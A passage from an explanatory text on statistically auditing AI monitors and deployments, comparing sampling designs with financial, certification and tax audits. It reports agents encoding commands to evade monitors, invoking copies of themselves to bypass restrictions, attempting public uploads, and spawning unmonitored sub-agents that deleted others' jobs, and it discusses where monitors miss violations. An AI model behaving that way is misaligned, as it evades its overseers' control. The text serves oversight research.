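| 0 | 30% | 100% | 0.15% |
| 995 | 30% | 60% | 0.25% |
| 48,500 | 30% | 3% | 5% |

Even if the staff read every flagged transcript twice, they could not tell which row they were in.

Precision can also mislead an overseer who is choosing between settings. Suppose the engineers raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only 1,000 transcripts, of which 800 are violations. Precision rises from 30% to 80% and reviewers see far fewer false alarms, so someone who judged the monitor only by its flags would call this an improvement, even though sensitivity falls from 60% to 32%.

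### OpenAI's coding agents and the reports of employees

OpenAI screens nearly all the work of the coding agents its employees use. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. By then it had screened tens of millions of trajectories (records of agent runs), and about 1,000 had triggered alerts of moderate severity.

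The behaviours it found included agents encoding commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

If there were 30 million trajectories, the thousand alerts came from about one in 30,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 97% chance of containing none of them. Even if every alert was correct, the alert count gives only a minimum for the violation rate. If an elusion sample of 3,000 contained no violations, the screen could still have missed up to 30,000, so its sensitivity could be as low as 3%.

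Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local setups. With 30 million trajectories in total, that could still be almost 30,000, or about 30 times the number of alerts. Unusual setups may also have unusual permissions, so the overseer shouldn't assume that these trajectories resemble the rest.

OpenAI also compared the alerts with problems that employees had reported, and the monitor had flagged all of them. This is useful evidence because the employees noticed the problems without relying on the monitor. If there were 20 such reports, a monitor that recognised fewer than 86% of similar problems would have less than a 5% chance of flagging all 20.

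The violations employees report may not be similar to the ones they miss. Employees report what they notice, such as a deleted file or a bizarre message, and those are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 violations, half are conspicuous and half are hidden. The monitor catches 99% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the hidden ones, and employees report 20 violations, all conspicuous. The monitor then has about an 82% chance of catching all 20, although its overall sensitivity is only 54.5%.

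Ecologists estimate an animal population by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals in both. An overseer might try the same calculation with violations. If the monitor catches 1,090 violations and employees report 20, all of which the monitor also caught, the estimate is 1,090. This implies that the monitor missed nothing, although the true total is 2,000. The method assumes that violations caught by one detector are no more likely than others to be caught by the second, which is doubtful for employees and monitors.

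Checking the monitor against employee reports is therefore a good way to find out whether it is badly broken. If the monitor had missed half of the reported cases, OpenAI would have known that it needed repair. But passing this check is little evidence that the monitor catches violations employees would not notice.

### Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic had to search a much larger collection after discovering a gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. It disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

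Anthropic's blocking classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build such a weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors vetted them, often with screening that could not have stopped even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

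The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic did not reach any review system. Anyone who later searched the classifiers' records would have found no problems from these platforms, and would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find any.

Anthropic went back and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period, instructing it to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

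| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Staff readings that The Next Web reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors or others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62, in full |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

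Reading all 62 transcripts in the last group was the right choice, because it leaves no sampling risk for that group. The result for the red-teaming group is less reassuring. If the 30 transcripts read were a random sample of the 378 flagged ones, finding no misuse rules out 35 or more cases among the 378 at 95% confidence, but there could still be as many as 34. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. A harmful question from a red-teamer looks like part of the job, so an attacker would have been hardest to recognise in this group.

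The Next Web does not mention any sample of the unflagged exchanges, but a news article could easily omit that detail, so Anthropic may still have taken one. An outside check of the reading would also have helped. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different section and was based only on the report, not the underlying transcripts.

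Suppose Anthropic drew 3,000 unflagged exchanges at random and found all of them clean. By the zero-findings bound, the misuse rate among unflagged exchanges would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 133 million unflagged exchanges could still include up to 133,000 cases of misuse, or about 166,000 if reviewers recognise only 80% of cases. To lower the limit to 100, reviewers would have to read about four million exchanges and find them all clean.

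The sample would still be worth taking because it would probably reveal a large failure, such as the scan skipping all messages in one language or from one vendor, if misuse was common in those messages. It could not show that nobody had asked for help with a weapon, because one determined person might account for only a few hundred exchanges (each contractor produced 2,660 on average).

Planted tests would reveal more about misuse this rare. Anthropic's staff could write realistic harmful requests in the style of contractors' messages, mix them into the data and count how many the model flags. Suppose the test showed that the scan catches at least half of harmful transcripts, and staff then read every flagged transcript and found no misuse. If there had been five harmful transcripts, the chance that the scan missed all of them would be 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the overseer could rule out five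 or more. If the scan caught only 10%, the overseer could still rule out 29 or more.

These limits are far below 133,000 because the scan covers every transcript, whereas the elusion sample covers one exchange in 44,000. But they depend on the planted requests resembling the real ones, and on the scan missing each harmful transcript independently of the others. If an attacker split dangerous questions into innocent-looking parts and the scan never detected this, it would miss every such transcript, even if there were a thousand. The staff would also have to read all 1,197 flagged transcripts, including those from Anthropic's own teams.

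### An audit that sampled both groups

Mohl and colleagues sampled the unflagged transcripts in an audit of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. They looked for flaws that make scores unreliable, such as an answer that the agent can find in a file or a broken tool that causes it to fail. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as monitors, with separate instructions for each of four kinds of flaw.

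To rule out a flaw rate of 5% in a benchmark, they planned on about 75 clean transcripts read by people or about 120 scanned by a monitor, assuming sensitivities of 80% and 50%. Measuring a monitor's sensitivity takes much more work, because only true violations provide information about it. They aimed for 100 confirmed violations, which means reading about 1,000 random transcripts at a violation rate of 10% and would mean about 40,000 at the overseer's rate of 0.25%.

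To save effort, they aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. Five reviewers graded 742 transcripts from the final test set. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations, and the resulting intervals are wide.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity (95% interval) | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity (95% interval) |
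|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
| Unclear answer format | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Broken tool | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

Five of the eight sensitivity estimates are below the 50% used to plan the sample of 120 transcripts. At a sensitivity of 17%, ruling out a 5% flaw rate would take about 350 clean transcripts.

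The weights explain much of the interval's width. If a monitor flags 50 of a benchmark's 500 transcripts and reviewers read 25 from each group, each flagged transcript they read has a weight of 2 and each unflagged one has a weight of 18. Ten violations among the flagged transcripts they read scale to an estimated 20. If they find no violations in the unflagged sample, the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 100%, but one violation there lowers it to 53% and two lower it to 36%. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on one or two transcripts that reviewers might reasonably have graded differently.

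Combining the two monitors helped with some flaws. When a flag from either monitor counted, they detected 78% of transcripts with broken tools but also flagged 17% of sound transcripts. Requiring closer agreement between the monitors reduced these rates to 10% and 3%. For finding flaws, counting either monitor's flag is usually better if people can check the extra flags.

Another weakness of the audit is that reviewers could see the monitors' output when they graded the final test set. A reviewer who reads a monitor's explanation of a flaw may be more likely to agree, and one who sees no flag may read less carefully. Both effects would make the monitors look better. Still, the monitors found real problems that reviewers would have struggled to notice unaided. For example, the CORE-Bench benchmark required agents to run a long analysis and report the labels on a graph, but the labels were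 already in the plotting code.

### Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

An overseer sometimes knows how many transcripts a monitor flagged but has no reviewed sample from that deployment. If someone has measured the monitor's error rates elsewhere, the overseer can correct the count with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening. The formula requires the monitor's specificity, the share of clean transcripts it leaves unflagged.

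Flags come from violations that the monitor catches and from clean transcripts that it flags by mistake. If p is the true violation rate:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the overseer's month, the monitor flags 0.5% of transcripts, with a sensitivity of 60.1% and a specificity of 99.65%. The formula gives 0.0015 / 0.5975, or 0.25%, which is correct. But if an earlier test had put specificity at 99.5%, the formula would give zero; at 99.7% it would give 0.33%, and at 99.4% a negative rate. Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 54,000 clean transcripts, so the formula is a poor choice for rare violations unless someone has tested the monitor on a very large scale.

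The formula also fails when the monitor barely distinguishes violations from clean transcripts, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the benchmark audit, Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 92% for broken tools. If it flagged 10% of a new set of transcripts, the formula would put the flaw rate at 22%. But the reported interval for sensitivity includes 10% and runs up to 46%, and the estimated flaw rate would be 100% at a sensitivity of 10% and 5% at 46%.

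Error rates from one setting may not apply in another. Mohl and colleagues found that their monitors wrongly flagged almost all transcripts from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, as showing that the agent had access to the answer. Searching for hidden information is part of that test. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84% for this flaw. If it flagged 95% of the CVE-Bench transcripts, correcting for those error rates would give an estimate that 146% of them were flawed. An overseer would notice that this is impossible, but might miss the error if a smaller difference between settings produced a plausible estimate.

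Prediction-powered inference avoids imported error rates. The overseer runs the monitor on everything, has people read a random sample from the same population, and uses the disagreements in that sample to correct the monitor's total:

p = flag rate over all transcripts + average of (human label − monitor label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the staff read a random sample of 1,000 of the overseer's transcripts and find three that the monitor wrongly flagged and one that it missed. The estimate is 0.5% + (1 − 3)/1,000, or 0.3%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the monitor is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

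The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, because the monitor makes 3,500 false alarms in the month, more than the number of real violations, and correcting for them adds noise. The overseer can reduce this noise by multiplying the monitor's labels by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. The best value here is about 0.3. The next table compares the methods with 1,000 human readings each.

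| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the monitor | 0.158 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the monitor | 0.212 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 0.3 | 0.143 |
| Two-phase review, 400 flagged and 600 unflagged | 0.129 |
| Two-phase review, 68 flagged and 932 unflagged | 0.107 |

The correction is worse than ignoring the monitor when it gives the monitor full weight. Two-phase review does best because it uses the monitor's flags to decide which transcripts people read, whereas the other methods use the flags only afterwards. Prediction-powered inference makes more sense when the overseer already has a random sample of human labels, or when the monitor produces finer scores than a simple flag.

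With the best weight, the share of human readings the method saves equals the squared correlation between human and monitor labels. At a violation rate of 5% and the error rates from the benchmark audit, the most sensitive monitor (93% sensitivity, 86% specificity) would save about 20% of the readings, while Sonnet 4.6's monitor for broken tools would save only about 0.5%.

Rare violations are a problem for this method too. The overseer's random sample of 1,000 contains none of the violations the monitor missed 37% of the time. When that happens, the usual confidence interval is too narrow, as it is in stratified sampling.

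### Correcting for the reviewers' errors

These methods assume that human labels are correct, but reviewers commonly miss some of the problems that researchers plant in material for inspection. If reviewers recognise a share r of violations, the overseer can correct for the misses by dividing the number found by r, provided that someone has checked each finding and r is the same in every group.

The recognition rate r may well differ between flagged and unflagged transcripts, because reviewers know that something is probably wrong in a flagged transcript and may read it more carefully. If they recognise 90% of the violations in flagged transcripts and 60% of those in unflagged ones, a complete reading of the overseer's month would find 1,350 of the 1,500 violations the monitor caught and 597 of the 995 it missed. The monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 69% when it is really 60%. Dividing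 both numbers by an average r of 80% gives a total of about 2,430, close to the true 2,495, but leaves the estimated sensitivity at 69%.

The overseer can prevent much of this by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. If some of the transcripts contain planted violations, the overseer can also measure r for each group. The planted cases have to include subtle ones, or the measured r will be too high.

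False findings also matter, especially in the elusion sample. When staff read 600 of 995,000 unflagged transcripts, each violation they report adds about 1,660 to the estimated total. A reviewer who wrongly reports one clean transcript in 1,000 would roughly double the estimated number of misses. A second person should therefore check every violation reported in the elusion sample, which takes little time because there are so few.

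### Whether full machine coverage makes sampling obsolete

A developer whose monitor can scan every transcript may argue that nobody needs to sample, and for finding violations this is largely correct. The overseer's monitor catches 1,500 violations in the month, while people reading 1,000 random transcripts would find two or three. A full scan also eliminates sampling risk for anything the monitor measures reliably, such as the number of transcripts containing a particular command.

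Screening every transcript doesn't eliminate non-sampling risk. A scan with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40% of violations whether it covers a thousand transcripts or a million, and the number of flags doesn't reveal the scan's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires cases whose true status people have established independently of the flag. People can't do that for a million transcripts, so they have to sample, plant violations or compare the flags with an independent record. As monitors improve, the elusion sample has to grow because misses become rarer.

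Systems that developers describe as monitoring everything often also use sampling. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors its employees' use of Claude. For most employees, one monitor covers all model outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. A more thorough monitor, which is also given the prompts, covers a 25% sample of the steps in which a common coding agent might take a consequential action. Coverage of other traffic with signs of tool use is 0.2%. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week.

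These samples are more likely to include repeated misbehaviour than a single harmful step. If an agent misbehaves in 20 separate steps that are eligible for the 25% sample, there is a 0.3% chance that the sample includes none of them. That monitor has a 75% chance of missing a single harmful step, though another monitor may catch it. In the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the sample would miss all 20 misbehaving steps 96% of the time.

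Anthropic also filters the flags before anyone reads them. According to thezvi, this second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true violations. Researchers who read only the remaining flags would not notice such a loss. If the first stage flags 1,000 real violations and 18,500 clean transcripts, for example, the filter might keep 400 of the violations and 100 of the clean transcripts. The researchers would then see 500 transcripts, 80% of them violations, and might think the system works very well, while the other 600 violations would be among the 19,000 discarded transcripts.

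Finding violations among those discarded flags takes little reading. About 3% of them are violations, so a reviewer who read 200 at random would find six on average and would find none only about once in 600 attempts. An overseer with a two-stage monitor should therefore treat discarded flags as a separate stratum from transcripts that no stage flagged. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts had a similar two-stage structure.

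Some activity may never reach the monitor. Anthropic excludes steps without tool calls, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. But thezvi objects that an agent could use those steps to plan or to try to persuade a user, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, much as Pinterest does with every item its users view.

Random review helps only if the activity is in the records the monitor receives. In one incident Anthropic disclosed, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with highly sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or permission checks. Staff noticed only because the original agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. An elusion sample of the monitor's unflagged transcripts could not have included these runs, but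 a sample of the cluster's own job records could have.

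## Choosing which deployments and organisations to inspect

The overseer with 20 deployments can draw transcripts from all of them at once, because they share one log. A regulator, or a company with thousands of AI systems, usually can't do this, because each deployment has its own log and permissions, and often its own lawyers. The staff must first choose which deployments to inspect, then choose transcripts within them. Statisticians call this two-stage cluster sampling.

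Suppose a regulator is responsible for 2,000 deployments that together produced 100 million transcripts in a year. Its staff can read 1,000 of them, so they pick 50 deployments at random and read 20 transcripts from each.

If auditors sampled transcripts from every deployment, the deployments would be strata, and any similarity among transcripts from the same deployment would make the estimate more precise. When auditors visit only some deployments, that similarity makes the estimate less precise, because a second transcript from the same deployment partly repeats the first while 1,950 deployments remain unseen.

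### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar transcripts in the same deployment are. It is 0 if two transcripts from one deployment are no more alike than two from different deployments, and 1 if every transcript in a deployment gives the same result. With m transcripts from each deployment, the variance of the estimated violation rate is larger than that of a simple random sample of the same total size by the design effect:

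design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from adding m results that each have variance σ². If they were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². A correlation of ρ between results adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 transcripts per deployment and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 1,000 transcripts therefore carry about as much information as 345 independent ones.

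Even a ρ of 0.1 has a large effect when violations are rare. If 1% of all transcripts contain a violation and the staff find one in a deployment, another random transcript from that deployment has a 10.9% chance (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) of containing one too.

| Deployments | Transcripts from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 |
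| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |

The staff can learn no more about the whole population from one deployment than from 1/ρ independent transcripts, which is 10 here, however many of the deployment's transcripts they read. Fifty deployments therefore provide at most as much information as 500 independent transcripts.

The design effect also weakens the evidence from a sample with no violations. If 1,000 independent transcripts contain none, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.3%. With the effective sample size of 345, the same formula gives 0.86%. That figure is only a rough guide, because ρ alone doesn't determine the chance that a clustered sample contains no violations. If violation rates across deployments follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary, the limit is 0.55%. But if a few deployments have violations in every transcript and the rest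 have none, the sample is equivalent to only 50 independent observations and the limit is 5.8%.

### When to add deployments and when to read more in each

If visiting a new deployment cost nothing, the staff should read one transcript from each of 1,000 deployments. In practice they have to negotiate access and learn what each agent is allowed to do. Let opening a deployment cost A and reading a transcript cost B. The number of transcripts per deployment that gives the most information for the money is:

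m = √[(A/B) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If opening a deployment costs $2,000 and reading a transcript costs $20, with ρ at 0.1, the best number of transcripts per deployment, m, is √(100 × 9), or 30. A budget of $100,000 then pays for 38 deployments and 1,140 transcripts, which give as much information as about 292 independent transcripts. With five transcripts per deployment, the same budget covers 47 deployments but gives the equivalent of only 168 independent transcripts. With 200 per deployment, it covers 16 deployments and gives the equivalent of 153, although the staff read 3,200 transcripts.

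The regulator should therefore add deployments when access is cheap or when deployments differ greatly. If all the logs sit in one database and opening another deployment costs no more than reading a transcript, the best m falls to three. Reading more transcripts in each deployment makes sense when access is expensive or deployments behave very similarly. With a ρ of 0.01 and the original costs, the best m is about 100. The regulator won't know ρ before the first round of inspections, but can then estimate it from how much more violation counts vary between deployments than chance would produce.

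This advice is for estimating an overall rate. To find as many violations as possible, the staff should instead keep reading in any deployment where they find one, since the next transcript there is about 11 times as likely as average to contain another. A decision about a single deployment needs enough readings from that deployment, because twenty clean transcripts rule out only a violation rate of 14% or more.

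The staff must also decide how likely each deployment should be to be selected. If they want to estimate the share of transcripts with a violation, they can make the chance of selection proportional to traffic and read 20 random transcripts from each selected deployment. If a deployment with 200,000 transcripts has a 10% chance of selection, each of its transcripts then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read if the deployment is selected. For a deployment with 2,000 transcripts, these chances are 0.1% and 1 in 100. Every transcript has the same overall chance of being read, 1 in 100,000, so the estimate needs no inverse-probability weights.

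However, the smaller deployment would wait an average of 1,000 years for an inspection. A regulator who wants to know what share of deployments are badly run should give each one the same chance of being inspected.

### The square-root rule for companies with many sites

Certification bodies have long had to choose which branches of a company to visit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, sets mandatory minimums for companies that run many sites under one management system. IAF (2023) requires the certifier to visit at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, at the first audit. The minimum falls to 0.6 times the square root in the yearly audits that follow. At renewal, it returns to the square root, or 0.8 times that if the management system has worked well.

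At least 25% of the sites visited must be chosen at random. The certifier picks the rest to differ as much as possible, considering complaints, earlier audit results, size, language and other factors. In IAF's example, the certifier visits 42 of a company's 1,700 local branches, at least 11 of them chosen at random.

IAF doesn't specify a confidence level or a tolerable rate, and the square root has no basis in sampling theory. The next table shows what the rule achieves if auditors find every visited site sound. The two right-hand columns use 95% confidence.

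| Sites | Visits required | Minimum random visits | Faulty share that the random visits rule out | Random visits needed to rule out 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 63% or more | 45 |
| 1,700 | 42 | 11 | 24% or more | 58 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 11% or more | 59 |

For a fixed level of assurance, the number of visits should hardly grow once a company has more than a few hundred sites. The square root keeps growing, so by this standard it gives too few visits for small companies and more than necessary for very large ones, at least if all the visits are random. The minimum number of random visits alone provides weak assurance at every size shown.

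The rule is more defensible as a check on head office than as an estimate. Certifiers may sample sites only if the sites do very similar work. They must also audit the central function, which must run internal audits at every site. If a certifier finds a fault at one site, the company must investigate whether other sites share it, and a major fault at any site blocks the certificate for the whole company until it is corrected. The company can't avoid this by dropping the problem site from its application. An AI overseer could usefully adopt the same consequences. For example, if a permission check fails in one deployment, the company should have to show why the same check works in the others.

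IAF doesn't allow this kind of sampling where sites do very different work. The certifier must visit every site at the first audit and at each renewal, and 30% of them in each year between. Many AI deployments would probably be too different to sample this way, since a customer-service bot and a coding agent share little beyond the underlying model.

The number of visits required depends on what counts as a site. *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation*, published by European Accreditation, describes a certifier that merged small sites into one before taking the square root of the number of sites. Its example company has 26 sites of five employees each, so the rule requires six visits. If the certifier merged them into nine sites, it would need only three.

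### Certifying the management of AI

Companies can now have their AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers use the IAF's square-root rule to apply part of that general standard, so the rule can also apply to AI certificates, although a scheme's own requirements take precedence. The final draft of 42006 that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote includes a separate clause on multi-site sampling.

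Even a strict rule on sites would not determine which deployments to inspect. IAF defines a site as a physical or virtual place where a company does work or provides a service. A company that runs 500 AI agents from one office may therefore have only one site, and the square-root rule would give a sample of one. The certifier would still look at how the company manages its agents, but the rule does not set how many agents to examine or how to pick them.

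NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, quotes some 42006 requirements that bear indirectly on that choice. They require the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. Starting from known incidents is a good way to find weak controls, but it is judgmental selection, and the team has little to work with if a company doesn't record its incidents.

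A buyer who sees such a certificate can reasonably infer that an outsider examined the company's procedures, but the certificate isn't evidence for any particular violation rate in the company's transcripts.

### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It uses the audit risk model and requires auditors to analyse inherent, control and detection risk for every obligation they check. The regulation also covers some uses of AI directly. Its preamble discusses how to audit chat functions that run on large language models, and advises auditors to assess the provider's controls first and then choose tests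 according to how robust those controls are.

Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample size and method to minimise detection risk, without interference from the platform. The sample must be representative. Where appropriate, the auditor must consider whether it covers the whole audit period, changes to the service, personalisation, and groups such as minors. The auditor must justify these choices in the audit report.

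The regulation's approach has a sounder statistical basis than the square-root rule. Its preamble describes sampling risk almost exactly as financial auditors do, and suggests either sampling from the separate groups that personalisation creates or stating a margin of error and justifying it. But the regulation sets no minimum sample size or confidence level, doesn't require random selection, and leaves the auditor to choose among at least six meanings of "representative".

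*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared what platforms and auditors disclosed in the first round of reports. The accounting firm EY was among the clearest. It tested 25 items from populations of more than 250, and 10% of smaller populations, with a minimum of five items. If it found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more.

Finding no errors in a sample of 25 items rules out only error rates of 11.3% or more. That is a very loose limit for millions of decisions about harmful content, since a platform that gets 5% of them wrong has a 28% chance of a clean sample. The smallest samples rule out even less. If an auditor checks five items out of 50 and finds no faults, up to 21 of the 50 could still be faulty.

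KPMG mostly used random samples, with larger samples for riskier controls. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical methods, and Sekwenz and colleagues could not tell from its reports when it used each. In its audit of the fashion retailer Zalando, Deloitte checked a sample of 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replying. Even if the sample was random and all 16 met the limit, as many as 17% of all replies could have been late.

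The duty to justify a sample therefore produced very uneven justifications. A regulator that wants comparable audits could keep Article 12's flexibility but require auditors to report the error rate that each sample could rule out.

### New York's audit of its hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023.

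In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies' bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

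The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about companies that had posted bias audits, rather than drawing them at random. Employers that used a hiring tool without posting a bias audit, perhaps the most obvious way to break the law, had no chance of selection.

That group could be very large. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every posted audit report they could find up to early November 2024, 44 in total. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the other 98% may not hire in the city or may use no tool that the law covers, so 98% isn't a rate of non-compliance either.

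The 17 problems can't support a claim such as "half of New York employers break the law", because they are potential violations, several may belong to the same company, and the companies had already obeyed the duty to publish. The department made the opposite error when it replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its own review could not have produced much evidence about employers in general.

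The comparison between the two reviewers is more informative, because both examined the same companies. If all 17 problems were real violations and included the city's one finding, the city caught about 6% of them. At that detection rate, ruling out a 5% violation rate would take about 1,000 randomly chosen companies with no violations found, instead of 59. Better selection would not have fixed the city's review. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

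Choosing whom to investigate by complaint worked no better. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It received few complaints and didn't find out why. It has since agreed to fix the routing and strengthen its reviews, but Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to set up a way to find violators other than through complaints.

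A random sample would need a sampling frame that doesn't depend on employers' own disclosures. The city could draw the sample from a list of employers that advertise jobs there, ask each one which tools it uses, and check the answers in interviews and demonstrations. The state auditors took a small step in this direction by searching federal employment cases and consumer complaints for companies that might fall under the law.

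### How the PCAOB picks audits to inspect

The PCAOB both writes standards for accounting firms and inspects the firms. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it inspects other firms that audit public companies at least once every three years. Within a firm, inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and some at random. They then examine selected parts of each audit, often the most difficult ones.

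PCAOB staff reported that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those they reviewed in 2024 had a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The board warns in its inspection reports that the selected audits don't necessarily represent a firm's work, so these rates may not apply to American company audits as a whole.

Choosing risky audits probably makes the published deficiency rate higher than the rate for all audits. Examining only parts of each audit makes it lower than a full examination would, because the unread parts may contain deficiencies too. The published rate doesn't show which effect is larger. The fall from 46% to 39% is also hard to interpret, because the mix of firms and the choice of risky audits change from year to year.

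Suppose inspectors review 60 audits, 48 chosen for risk and 12 drawn at random, and find deficiencies in 24 of the first group and three of the second. The combined rate is 45%. The estimate for the whole population from the random group is 25%, but with only 12 audits the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%. An inspector of AI deployments who uses both methods should publish the two results separately. The random result will often be very imprecise, but only it estimates the population's rate, and results from several years can be combined to improve precision.

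### Random and risk-scored tax audits

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs separate audits for its two purposes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study carried out with the agency, describes both.

The IRS's research audits cover a stratified random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year, and examiners check each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. One estimate put the gap at $441 billion before late payments and enforcement. Operational audits are narrower and aim to recover money. A formula scores returns by the likelihood of a significant correction, and a high score raises the chance of an audit.

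The IRS fits the formula only to the random audits, not the operational ones. This prevents the loop in which an overseer reads more from a deployment because earlier reading there found violations. If a new kind of evasion spreads among people with low scores, the random audits can detect it and the IRS can refit the formula to account for it.

Running separate random and operational audits costs money and erodes goodwill, because random audits fall on many people who did nothing wrong. The operational audits also add nothing to the estimate of the tax gap. Henderson and colleagues therefore tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

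### Learning where to audit without biasing the estimate

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, runs once a year:

1. A statistical model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. The auditors may set aside a few of the highest predictions for certain audit.
3. A formula turns the other predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour high predictions.
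4. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar scores.
5. It repeatedly picks a group, with a probability proportional to the group's average score, and then picks a return within it at random.
6. The results, weighted by the inverse of each return's selection probability, estimate the average underpayment. They also go back into the model for later years.

As in Pinterest's risk-weighted sampling, poor predictions don't bias the estimate, and a minimum probability for each group limits the weights.

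The researchers tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the result of every return. Each simulated year had more than 10,000 returns and allowed 600 audits. Results arrived a year late, as they do in reality, so every method had to pick at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
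|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
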